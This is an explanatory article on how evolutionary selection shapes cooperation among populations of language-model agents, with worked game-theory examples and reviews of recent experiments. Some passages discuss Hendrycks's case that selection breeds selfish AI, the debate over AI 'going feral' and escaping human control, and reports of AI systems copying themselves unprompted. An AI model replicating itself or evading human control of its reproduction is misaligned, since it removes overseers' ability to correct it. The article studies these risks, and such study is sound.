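# Evolutionary selection and cooperation in populations of AI agents, and how cooperation is measured

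## Selection, social dilemmas and what counts as cooperation

Evolution by natural selection can happen in any population whose members differ, pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of copies, even if they have no genes and aren't alive. A population of AI agents can meet these conditions. Most agents in recent experiments are LLM agents, which are programs that prompt a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to choose their actions. If someone copies the agents that earn more and discards the rest, the population changes over generations in ways that nobody wrote into any single agent.

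The direction of that change matters most where the agents' interests partly conflict. In a social dilemma, each agent earns more by defecting, yet all earn more if all cooperate than if all defect. Biologists and economists have long asked how cooperation survives in such situations. Researchers now also ask whether selection increases or reduces cooperation among AI agents, and how an observer could tell.

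### How a population of agents evolves

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard statement of the three conditions that selection requires: individuals differ, the differences affect how many of them survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that made the difference. If agents are identical, there are no differences to select. If success has no effect on copying, the population drifts by chance. If copies do not resemble their originals, a successful agent's advantage is lost when that agent is gone.

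Suppose an experimenter gives each of twenty LLM agents a prompt of a few sentences on how to treat its partners. After some rounds of play, she deletes the ten lowest earners and copies the prompts of the other ten, asking a language model to reword each copy slightly. The prompts vary, the copies inherit most of the text, and payoff determines which prompts remain. The rewording step is the mutation operator, which is whatever changes a strategy when it is copied. Digital copying is close to perfect, so without this step the experiment would soon run out of new variants. Unlike random typos, however, a language model's rewrites may drift toward politer, more generous wording whatever the payoffs are. A careful study therefore adds a neutral condition, a control run that keeps the copying and rewriting but picks the parents at random.

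Prompts are one possible carrier of inheritance. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add memories, tools, code, policies and adapters (small add-on sets of weights that adjust a model). Variation can come from rewriting, fine-tuning or merging models, and selection from benchmarks, user engagement or market performance. An agent can also pass on what it learned during its lifetime, which animals mostly cannot do through their genes. If every agent in an experiment calls the same model and only the prompts vary, selection does not act on the model's weights or on any habits training left in them.

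The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of self-modifying coding agents, already meets all of Lewontin's conditions for selection. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and scores that version on programming tests chosen by humans. The scores largely determine which agents produce offspring.

### The donation game

The simplest social dilemma is the donation game. Two agents meet. Each can cooperate, which means paying a cost c so that the other gains a larger benefit b, or defect, which means paying nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, the agent choosing the row earns:

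| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| Defect | b = 3 | 0 |

Whatever the partner does, defecting earns 1 more. Yet two defectors go home with nothing where two cooperators would have had 2 each.

In a well-mixed population of many such agents, each is equally likely to meet any other. Suppose some agents cooperate unconditionally, the others defect unconditionally, and none remembers or recognises anybody. If the cooperators' share is x, an agent of either kind meets a cooperator with probability x and so receives bx on average. Cooperators also lose c, so their average payoff is bx − c, while defectors' is bx. The difference is c at every value of x. Raising b doesn't reduce it, because cooperators and defectors are equally likely to receive donations.

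To turn payoffs into evolution, theorists often use the replicator dynamics, an equation in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the population average. The average here is x(bx − c) + (1 − x)bx, which simplifies to (b − c)x. Cooperators fall short of that average by c(1 − x), and multiplying the shortfall by their share gives

dx/dt = −c x(1 − x)

The right-hand side is negative whenever both types are present, so cooperators decline from any starting point short of 100%. Solving the equation shows that the ratio of cooperators to defectors is multiplied by e^(−ct) after time t. If cooperators start at 90%, a ratio of 9 to 1, and c = 1, the ratio after five time units is 9 × e^(−5), or about 0.06, and cooperators make up about 6% of the population. They lose their majority after 2.2 units. Although selection favours the agents earning more at every moment,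 the average payoff falls from 1.8 to roughly 0.11 over the five units, and nearly all agents end up earning less.

The equation assumes a population so large that chance effects average out. Experiments with LLM agents can use far smaller populations, which are usually modeled with the Moran process. It copies one agent at a time, with probability proportional to fitness, and the copy replaces an agent drawn at random. Without mutation, one strategy eventually replaces all others, which is called fixation. In a population of ten, a variant that has no effect on fitness and starts with one agent reaches fixation 10% of the time. In an example that again uses b = 3 and c = 1, each agent's payoff is averaged over the other nine, and fitness depends on it weakly (as e raised to a tenth of the payoff). A lone cooperator among nine defectors then takes over about 5% of the time, and a lone defector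 among nine cooperators about 17%. Selection favors the defector, but cooperation can still take over by chance, so a single run that ends in full cooperation is weak evidence that selection favors it.

Payoff-based imitation produces much the same results without deleting any agents. An agent compares its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random, and the more the other's payoff exceeds its own, the more likely it is to adopt the other's strategy. This is the natural model when agents revise their own prompts after seeing which agents did well.

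This result assumes unconditional players who mix at random, so it does not predict what real agents will do. Suppose instead that cooperators always give up c but are more likely than defectors to receive a donation. Cooperation then spreads only if b times the difference in those two probabilities exceeds c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the difference must exceed 1/3. Memory of a partner, reputation and living in separate groups can each create such a difference. Punishment instead lowers the payoff from defection.

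### An act, an outcome or a strategy

People use the word "cooperation" for an act, an outcome or a strategy, and a measure of one can be a poor guide to the others. The act is a single decision to give up c. The cooperation rate is the share of such acts among all decisions where cooperation was possible. The outcome is how well the population does, usually measured by welfare, which is its total or average payoff. A strategy is a rule for choosing acts, and the kind that matters for evolution sustains cooperation when defectors appear.

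A population's cooperation rate can be a poor guide to how well its members do. If b is 0.5 and c stays at 1, every donation destroys half a unit of value. A population that always cooperates then averages −0.5 per encounter and would do better if nobody donated. If every agent instead receives 5 units a round regardless of behaviour, a population of pure defectors averages 5, which is more than full cooperation earns in the original game. The rules may also amount to a harmony game, in which cooperating is the selfishly best move and there is no social dilemma.

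The difference between acts and strategies is harder to see. Suppose one population consists of unconditional cooperators and another of conditional cooperators, which help cooperators and withhold help from defectors. Without defectors, both populations have a cooperation rate of 100% and an average payoff of 2, so a test in self-play, where copies of one strategy fill every position, cannot distinguish them. If a few defectors are added, the first population moves down the curve derived above, while in the second the defectors may soon receive no help. Conversely, a conditional cooperator surrounded by defectors will have a very low cooperation rate, though the same agent would sustain cooperation among cooperators.

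The worked example had a cooperation rate of 90% and a welfare of 1.8 on its first day, but none of its agents had a strategy that could sustain cooperation. Any index built from those two figures would still have indicated a healthy population.

### Who does the selecting

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI development will satisfy Lewontin's conditions and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. By selfish he meant behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. In his account, competition drives this selection because firms and governments adopt the agents that perform best. An agent held to "don't get caught breaking the law" has all the options of one held to "don't break the law", and others besides. Altruism does evolve in nature, through kinship and reciprocity, but Hendrycks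 doubted that either would protect people, who are not related to AIs and would have little to offer systems far more capable than themselves. He thought reciprocity might well emerge among AIs, so evidence that AI agents learn to cooperate with one another would not refute his concern about how they would treat people.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but they reject Hendrycks's inference that the systems will therefore tend to become selfish. Lewontin's definition doesn't specify who or what does the selecting, and they argue that the tendency toward selfishness comes from blind selection. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders made many of them meek and obedient by not letting dogs that bit people reproduce. Boudry and Friederich's test of domestication is control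 over reproduction, and by that test current AI systems are domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. They add that domesticated does not mean safe, because breeders have also produced fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AIs were to "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources.

The donation game suggests that what selection rewards matters more than whether a person or a blind process does the selecting. A breeder who copies agents according to their own payoffs will breed defectors, even with full control over reproduction and no ill intent. If the breeder instead copies them according to the benefit they confer on others, the fitness of cooperators exceeds that of defectors by b, and the replicator equation becomes dx/dt = b x(1 − x), where x is the share of cooperators. With b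 = 3, a population that starts with 10% cooperators reaches 98% in two time units.

This bears on the pair's argument about markets. They rightly observe that aviation and nuclear power grew safer under competition because customers, regulators and liability law penalised accidents. But a passenger who picks a safe airline is protecting herself, whereas in a social dilemma the harm falls on someone else and the defecting agent's owner gains from it. Regulation and liability might still correct that, but there is little reason to expect consumer choice alone to do so.

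In 2026, biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI". According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments and control erodes. They argue that in ecosystems, selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

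Boudry answered in May with Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). Another version of that essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes the trio's objections to the domestication analogy and replies to each. They object that where anyone can download and modify a model, many selectors shape fitness, which looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that dogs and crops also came from thousands of uncoordinated breeders, and that varied tastes make convergence on one selfish type less likely. That would be right if the tastes did vary, but users who disagree about everything else may all prefer the agent that earns them the most, and in a social dilemma that shared preference is enough to produce such convergence. The trio also object that breeders of cattle never selected for the ability to escape control, whereas developers select AIs for cognitive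 capacity, which control depends on. Boudry points to chess programs, which became far stronger than any grandmaster and no harder to manage, but the comparison is somewhat limited because a chess program can only move pieces.

In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) relied partly on precaution in *Reply to Boudry*, arguing that regulators should not wait for certainty when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. They added that breeders of complex AIs can judge them only by outward behaviour, so rare catastrophic failures may go undetected, and that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting. They conceded that this copying is not yet a product of evolution. Lewontin's list requires more than replication. Most computer viruses also replicate, but they do not adapt because they have no source of variation.

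In the latest essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution ignores the benefits forgone, and that breeders judged animals by outward traits for millennia without knowing any genetics. He still endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. His most interesting claim is that a deployed language model that misleads someone has no stake in the deception, because its propagation does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. He contrasts this with a gene, which he argues has interests because its future prevalence depends on what it does.

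That may be a fair description of an ordinary chatbot, but not of agents in any experiment that copies them according to their payoffs. In such an experiment, a prompt that leads its agent to cheat profitably is copied more often, so the experimenter has created the feedback loop that Boudry says is missing.

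## Repeated play: selection among strategies that remember their partner

In the one-off donation game, the exploited agent cannot retaliate against a defector. If the same two agents are likely to meet many times and can remember what happened, an agent that defects may lose donations it would have received later. Biologists call this mechanism direct reciprocity, and Robert Trivers proposed it in 1971 to explain help between unrelated animals. It can reverse the result of the previous section if another meeting is likely enough and enough agents reciprocate.

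### How likely another round must be

Keep b = 3 and c = 1, and let each pair play another round with probability w. A match then lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, which is ten rounds if w = 0.9. Tit-for-tat, the best-known reciprocal strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Against constant defection it donates once, gets nothing back and stops. Over a whole match, the agent choosing the row earns on average:

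| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | (b − c)/(1 − w) = 20 | −c = −1 |
| Always defect | b = 3 | 0 |

Suppose nearly everybody plays tit-for-tat. A lone defector earns b per match while the others earn (b − c)/(1 − w), so defection cannot spread if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b. Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c > b − wb, which simplifies to

w > c/b

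A donor gives up c now and gets b back if there is another round, which happens with probability w, so the donor gains on average when wb exceeds c. With these numbers, w must exceed 1/3.

Tit-for-tat can keep defectors out when this condition holds, but spreading among defectors is harder. If tit-for-tat's share of the population is x and w = 0.9, its players have an average payoff of 20x − (1 − x) and defectors have an average payoff of 3x, so tit-for-tat grows when x is above 1/18, or about 5.6%. The general threshold is c(1 − w)/(w(b − c)), which rises to one half at w = 0.5 and to the whole population at w = 1/3.

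In a population of ten agents, the threshold is two tit-for-tat players. A lone tit-for-tat player has nobody to reciprocate with and earns less than the defectors, but two earn more. With the same weak selection as in the earlier Moran example, and payoffs counted per round, a lone tit-for-tat player takes over about 12% of the time, compared with 5% for an unconditional cooperator and 10% for a variant with no effect on fitness. A lone defector takes over about 6% of the time among nine tit-for-tat players, compared with 17% among unconditional cooperators.

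Once tit-for-tat has driven out defectors, however, unconditional cooperators earn exactly what tit-for-tat players earn, so their share can rise by chance. This can let defectors back in, because a defector earns only 3 in a match against a tit-for-tat player but 30 against an unconditional cooperator. If tit-for-tat's share is y, a new defector earns an average of 3y + 30(1 − y) per match, which exceeds the residents' 20 when y is below 10/27, or about 37%.

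The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous around 1980 by inviting people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and playing them against one another. Tit-for-tat won the first tournament, with 14 entries, and then a second with 63. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that simulations that added selection almost always ended in mutual cooperation, mostly with tit-for-tat in the lead. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs and a related but more elaborate strategy won 31%, so Axelrod's single run could easily have had another winner. They also found that the original field especially favoured tit-for-tat. Several little-known entries performed strongly in more varied fields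 and under noise.

### Strategies written by language models

LLM agents that choose each move of a repeated game as it comes have missed patterns as simple as an opponent copying their last move. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, therefore asked models to write a whole strategy in advance, which also lets a person inspect it before use. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be "aggressive", "cooperative" or "neutral", collected 25 strategies under each label, and had GPT-4o translate them all into Python.

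Each match lasted 1,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators got 3 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 5 while its partner got nothing. The default prompt described the game openly. A "refine" prompt had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt, and a "prose" prompt disguised the game as a real situation such as a trade negotiation. In one disguise, academic scientists decided whether to hide findings from a colleague. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for this version, so the experimenters changed the setting to commercial engineering.

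A Moran process then selected among the labels in a population of twelve agents. For each match, an agent drew one of the 25 strategies under its label at random. Its fitness was its total payoff from playing every other agent, and each run continued until only one label remained. There was no mutation, so selection acted only on the three original labels. If the labels made no difference to payoffs, each would win in proportion to its starting share, so the baseline is 33% in a population that starts with four agents of each label.

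Aggressive strategies took over much less often, in 13% to 19% of the 100 runs per condition with GPT-4o's strategies and 4% to 16% with Claude's. They usually failed to take over even though they often beat their opponents in individual matches. Under the default prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 points a round against cooperative ones, which averaged only 1.55, but two cooperative strategies earned 3.00 each when they met. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) calls a strategy that never lets its opponent come out ahead a "rival", and a generous one that achieves mutual cooperation a "partner". Rivals do well in head-to-head matches, while partners do well in large populations, where an agent's success depends on its total over all its matches.

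Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. The population again had twelve agents, but each condition had 500 runs. When the population started balanced and every move was carried out as intended, strategies labelled cooperative won more often than either of the other two types in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. The paper's first version reported nine, before he replaced some incomplete sets of strategies for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Aggressive strategies won between 2% and 27% of the runs, always less than their starting share.

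Claude 4.6's default strategies ended in a cooperative population 49% of the time and a neutral one 49% of the time. Neither figure means much, because cooperative and neutral strategies play almost identically. Both usually open with cooperation and then follow something close to tit-for-tat, so chance alone would produce a roughly even split.

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026), a study of four Chinese laboratories, shows that such counts can depend on which model translates the strategies into code. The cooperative label came first in only six of twelve combinations, but the count rose to nine when a different model translated about a tenth of the strategies. Every change was a swap between cooperative and neutral. The share of runs that aggression won is a more stable measure, since it moved by at most four percentage points.

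Aggression's loss is unsurprising at these payoffs. Over 1,000 rounds, two tit-for-tat players average 3 points a round. When tit-for-tat meets constant defection, it averages 0.999 and the defector 1.004. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads among constant defectors from any share above about 1 in 2,000, and in these experiments strategies labelled cooperative or neutral together make up at least a third of the starting population. The default strategies of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max match these averages to within a thousandth of a point, and aggressive strategies won 1% of their balanced runs.

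Willis and colleagues and Zúñiga Bolívar both suggest that training models to follow human values may have given them a cooperative bias. That may be true, but competent reciprocal strategies written by people should also win under these conditions, and neither project reports running a Moran process on such strategies. A model that writes tit-for-tat when told to be neutral may simply be playing well. *CoopEval* found that recent models consistently defect in single-shot dilemmas, which suggests that repetition matters more here than any general tendency to be generous.

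A better test of that idea varies w. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic choose their moves round by round in evolutionary tournaments against classic strategies. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round, so w was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. The lowest value is below the 1/3 threshold in the worked example. Across almost 32,000 decisions, Google's models played more aggressively than OpenAI's. Zúñiga Bolívar reports the same pattern in his data.

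In the May study, each company's model translated its own strategies into code, so apparent differences in disposition between companies could have reflected programming ability. The August study removed that problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini translate all the strategies. Under the default prompt, aggressive strategies won between 1% of balanced runs (Qwen3-Max) and 9% (DeepSeek V4 Pro), with an average of 5% for both the Chinese and the Western models. The 500 runs make these percentages precise for one set of 75 strategies per model and prompt, but they cannot show how much the results would change if the same model wrote another 75.

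### What the payoff ratio assumes

To compare models, Zúñiga Bolívar introduced the Index of Differential Capabilities. It takes the average payoff of the aggressive label against aggressive, cooperative and neutral opponents and divides it by the same average for the cooperative label. A value of 1 means parity, and lower values mean that cooperation pays better. Claude 4.6's published payoffs under the default prompt give:

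Aggressive: (1.000 + 1.893 + 1.861)/3 = 1.585

Cooperative: (1.890 + 2.982 + 2.988)/3 = 2.620

Index: 1.585/2.620 = 0.605

This Moran process copies agents in proportion to their payoffs, so a payoff ratio is a suitable measure. At a ratio of 0.605, an aggressive agent is about 60% as likely to be copied as a cooperative one.

But the equal weights are accurate only if an agent meets all three kinds of opponent equally often. That is roughly true when a balanced population starts out, but selection soon changes the mix. For GPT-4o's default strategies, the index of 0.82 suggests a clear advantage for cooperation, but that advantage disappears in a population that starts with eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral. An aggressive agent then faces seven others like itself, while a cooperative agent faces eight aggressive agents and only one other cooperator. Weighted by those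 encounters, both kinds of agent average about 1.94 a round. In the experiment, aggressive agents took over the population 66% of the time from that start, almost exactly their 67% share of the initial population.

GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 1.81 against one another, while cooperative strategies earned only 1.55 against them. The conference version of the study, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (Willis, Du and Leibo, 2025), warns that aggression could sustain itself under such conditions. By contrast, Claude 4.6's default cooperative strategies earn more than its aggressive ones against every kind of opponent, including aggressive ones, because its aggressive strategies defect constantly against one another but cooperate in about 30% of rounds with cooperative partners. The choice between cooperative and aggressive strategies is therefore a harmony game, even though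 each round is still a prisoner's dilemma. The same holds for nine of the twelve combinations in the May study.

### Mistakes and aggressive majorities

Real agents misread messages and make mistakes when they act. The experiments imitate this with noise, a 10% chance in every round that an agent's move flips to its opposite. Noise lowers tit-for-tat's scores because one accidental defection sets off a chain of retaliation that lasts until another accident interrupts it. In the long run, two tit-for-tat players spend equal time in each of the four combinations of moves and average 2.25 points a round. Two agents that never retaliated would average 2.89, but any defector could exploit them.

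The table gives the percentage of runs that aggression won for selected models and prompts. The indices for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 follow from their published payoffs, and all the indices are for play without noise.

| Model and prompt | Index | Balanced | Balanced, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 0.82 | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 0.60 | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
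| Claude Sonnet 4.6, default | 0.61 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, refine | 0.91 | 23 | 29 | 59 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, default | 0.45 | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prose | 0.82 | 24 | 40 | 65 | 77 |
| Qwen3-Max, default | 0.43 | 1 | 44 | 19 | 77 |
| GLM-5.1, prose | 0.80 | 21 | 41 | 70 | 80 |
| *Labels make no difference* | 1.00 | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Without noise, cooperation usually recovers even from an aggressive majority. Aggression ended below its 67% starting share in all twelve combinations in the May study and in eleven of twelve in the August study. With noise, most of this resistance to aggression disappears. Aggression won 52% to 77% of the runs in May and 55% to 80% in August. It exceeded 67% in six of the Chinese combinations and in three of the Western ones, although the May paper's text counts only two. The paper's figures also put Gemini 3.1 Pro at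 70% with the prose prompt, which is within sampling error of 67%. Qwen3-Max's default strategies were very effective without noise, but with noise it did almost as badly as any model. In both 2026 studies, the models had written separate strategies for the noisy game, so they had a chance to account for noise.

Willis and colleagues suggest that noise makes aggression harder to detect. Without noise, a partner that defects after a run of cooperation must have meant to, but in a noisy game the defection may be an accident, so restrained aggression can go unpunished. Their payoffs point to a second cause. When noise was added, the average payoff of Claude 3.5's aggressive strategies under the default prompt barely changed, going from 1.47 to 1.51 a round. Pairs of cooperative strategies fell from 2.99 to 2.07, which is less than two tit-for-tat players would earn. The index rose from 0.60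 to 0.80 almost entirely because the cooperative strategies earned less.

Comparing how much aggressive and cooperative strategies earn against aggressors without noise predicts many of the cases in which aggression wins with noise. In the May data, aggressive strategies earned more in three combinations. These were the same three in which aggression won most often from a balanced start with noise, and the same three that exceeded 67% in the noisy majority case. The pattern was weaker in the August data. Aggressive strategies earned more against aggressors in four combinations, and aggression won most often under balanced noise in all four, but it also did so in two DeepSeek combinations where aggressive strategies did not have this advantage.

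### Aggressive in name

A label such as "aggressive" is only an instruction, and models interpret it differently. Zúñiga Bolívar measured how often each kind of strategy cooperated. Under the default prompt, Qwen3-Max's "aggressive" strategies never did, while those of GLM-5.1, from the Chinese laboratory Zhipu, cooperated in 28% of rounds with one another and in 32% with cooperative partners. In the May study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's "aggressive" strategies cooperated even more often, 41% of the time with one another and 63% of the time with everyone else. How much cooperation remains after "aggressive" strategies take over a population therefore depends on the model.

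The refine prompt, which has a model criticise its own work, made Claude 4.6's aggressive strategies more successful but also far more cooperative. The model's index rose from 0.605 to 0.913, and in runs without noise that began with an aggressive majority, aggression won 59% of the time instead of 12%. These results seem to support Willis and colleagues' warning that self-criticism makes aggressive strategies more viable. But two refined aggressors playing each other averaged 2.43 points a round, compared with 1.00 before refinement, when they defected constantly.

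The gap between the default and refined strategies nearly closes when each outcome's frequency is multiplied by what the surviving population would earn. The expected payoff is about 2.75 points a round for the default strategies and 2.65 for the refined ones, assuming that two neutral strategies earn what a cooperative strategy earns against a neutral one. Aggressive takeovers became almost five times as common, but expected welfare fell by only about 4%. Counting only which type of strategy won would therefore suggest a collapse of cooperation, even though payoffs changed little.

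### Prompts that evolve on a network

In all the Moran experiments, selection acted only on strategies that existed from the start. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, let new strategies arise. In this study, 50 GPT-4o agents, each with a position in a network, played the repeated prisoner's dilemma using strategies written as prompts in English, French or Hindi. The prompts replicated and mutated for 100 generations.

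Cooperation persisted in every language and on every network, but it was most stable on scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many links and most agents have few. It swung between extremes on complete networks, where every agent is linked to every other, and on star networks, where all links run through one central agent. Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco explained in 2005 why scale-free networks can favour cooperation in simpler models. A cooperating hub earns a lot from its many cooperative neighbours, so others copy it. When a hub defects, its neighbours copy its defection, which leaves it with nobody to exploit.

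On most networks, agents that cooperated more also had higher fitness, as one would expect if selection were maintaining cooperation. Complete and star networks lacked that correlation, so the survival of cooperation there needs another explanation. The swings in cooperation on the complete network, which is a well-mixed population, could be the cycle described earlier, in which unconditional cooperators drift in among the reciprocators until defectors can exploit them. They could also come from chance or from the way the prompts mutated.

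A network's effect on copying may also differ from its effect on play. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) tested agents without selection and found that GPT-4 cooperated more with randomly assigned strangers than with fixed neighbours, whereas people did the reverse. If GPT-4o behaves similarly, scale-free networks probably help by changing which prompts spread, since stable partners alone would not make the agents more cooperative.

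Results also varied by language. French populations were the most volatile, Hindi ones drifted towards defection, and English ones kept a balanced mix of strategies. GPT-4o may play differently when its instructions are in Hindi, but the mutation operator may also make Hindi prompts less cooperative when it rewrites them. A neutral condition in each language would distinguish these explanations. If Hindi prompts still drifted towards defection, the rewriting would be responsible.

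## Reputation: cooperation passed on between generations of language-model agents

Tit-for-tat works only between agents that are likely to meet again. In a large population, most encounters may be between strangers, so an agent that gets nothing back from a partner may never have a chance to retaliate. Other agents can retaliate for it if they know how that partner behaved. Biologists call this mechanism indirect reciprocity. An agent helps a stranger because a record of helping makes other agents more likely to help it later.

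### What a reputation must record

Suppose that every agent in the donation game donates unless it knows that its partner refused to donate last time, and let q be the probability that it knows the partner's record. An agent that always donates then always receives. One that never donates receives only from agents that don't know its record, which happens with probability 1 − q. As in the first section, cooperation pays if b times the difference between these two probabilities exceeds c. The difference is q, so the condition is

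qb > c

The condition has the same form as w > c/b, but the probability of knowing the partner's past replaces the probability of another round. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is again one third.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund built a well-known model on this idea in 1998. In their "image scoring", a donation raises an agent's score, a refusal lowers it, and donors help any partner whose score is high enough. As with tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperators can spread among the scorers by random drift, which lets defectors return. Even if every record is public, a new defector does better than the residents once scorers fall below c/b of the population, which is a third with these numbers.

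Image scoring also gives the agents that use it a reason to stop refusing defectors. An agent that refuses a defector saves c, but its own score falls, and with probability q its next partner knows this and withholds b. Refusing therefore loses more than it saves, on average, whenever qb exceeds c, which is the same condition that makes donating worthwhile.

The remedy is to consider whom an agent refused. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found that if agents are rated either "good" or "bad", eight norms can keep cooperation stable. All eight require donors to refuse bad partners, and all let a good donor keep its good name when it does so. To follow such a norm, a donor needs second-order information, which means knowing what its partner did and how the partner's own partner had behaved before that.

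### Twelve agents, ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether LLM agents would develop norms of this kind without being given them. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, so the results are best read as a record of how those models behaved.

Each population had twelve agents, all built on the same model. Before play began, each agent read the rules and wrote itself a one-sentence strategy. Each agent started with 10 units of a resource. In every round, half the agents were donors and half were recipients, and they swapped roles the next round. A donor could give away any part of its units, and the recipient got double that amount, so b was twice c.

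After 12 rounds, only the six richest agents survived. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and final scores, presented as advice from the best-performing half, and modified that advice to create their own strategies. The new population of twelve then started again with 10 units each. Each model had five runs of ten generations.

Each donor saw a short chain of past behaviour. If the recipient was A, the donor saw what fraction A had given the last time it was a donor, say to B, what fraction B had given to C before that, and what fraction C had given before that. In principle, this is enough to judge whether A had a good reason to be stingy. From the second round on, every donor knew its recipient's latest act, so q was effectively 1, well above the threshold of 1/2 for doubled donations.

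In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, agents must have met some partners more than once. All twelve agents swapped roles every round, so they formed two sets of six, and each agent could be paired only with the six in the other set. Over 12 rounds, that means two meetings with each possible partner on average. Vallinder and Hughes write that no agent met the same partner twice, a restriction meant to exclude direct reciprocity. The repeat meetings probably matter little, because a donor's prompt contained no record of its own earlier meetings.

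They also did not tell the agents how many rounds there would be, so that no agent could plan to stop giving at the end. But the prompt included the number of the current round, and selection always came after round 12. A strategy that happened to give nothing in that round would have had an advantage even if the agent using it did not know why.

### How small differences become large ones

Vallinder and Hughes measured cooperation by the average resources that agents held after the last round. This is a measure of welfare, and it grows in a way that makes it hard to read. Let D be what each donor holds at the start of a round and R what each recipient holds, and suppose every donor gives the same fraction d. The donor keeps (1 − d)D and the recipient ends up with R + 2dD. They then swap roles, so the values for the next round are

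D′ = R + 2dD

R′ = (1 − d)D

If d = 0.5, holdings of 10 and 10 become 20 and 5, then 25 and 10. After 12 rounds they are 577 and 211, with an average of 394. The same calculation for other fractions gives:

| Fraction every donor gives | Average after 12 rounds | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.03% |
| 20% | 37 | 0.1% |
| 40% | 172 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 394 | 1.3% |
| 60% | 931 | 3.0% |
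| 70% | 2,240 | 7.3% |
| 80% | 5,413 | 18% |
| 90% | 12,996 | 42% |
| 100% | 30,720 | 100% |

Giving ten percentage points more roughly doubles a population's outcome anywhere on this scale, and more than doubles it in the upper half. A population that gives 60% therefore looks more than twice as cooperative as one that gives 50%, and one that gives 80% still reaches less than a fifth of the maximum.

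Averaging final resources over runs distorts the result further. If donors give 40% in four runs and 80% in the fifth, mean final resources are about 1,220. Converting that figure back into a donation rate gives 63%, but the average donation rate across the runs is 48%.

A single game would have been a poor basis for selection. Every donor in the example behaves identically, but the agents that receive in the last round finish far ahead, with 577 against 211. Vallinder and Hughes therefore had each generation play two games, so that every agent received in the last round of one of them, and ranked the agents by their average across the two games.

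### Claude's rise and its two failures

Averaged over the five runs, the Claude populations' final resources rose from generation to generation, while Gemini's showed no reliable trend. GPT-4o's started low and fell in all five runs. Vallinder and Hughes (2025) plot the individual runs in a three-page version of the paper for AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. The axes go up to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. If all donors gave the same share, reaching those limits would take donations of about 81%, 55% and 21%. Claude's limit is 150 times GPT-4o's, but the corresponding donation is only about four times as large.

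Claude generated cooperative communities in three of its five runs, so Vallinder and Hughes overstate the result when they write, in their 2024 paper's discussion, that it "reliably generates cooperative communities". First-generation donors gave 50%, 53% and 54% on average in the successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the failed ones. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population may be doomed to mutual defection if its initial cooperation falls below some threshold. This is plausible, because donors who respond to what they see will amplify an early difference. But even if early generosity had no effect, the two failed runs would have the lowest first-generation donations one time in ten. The supplement plots ten more Claude runs but omits their first-generation donations, which would have allowed a much better test.

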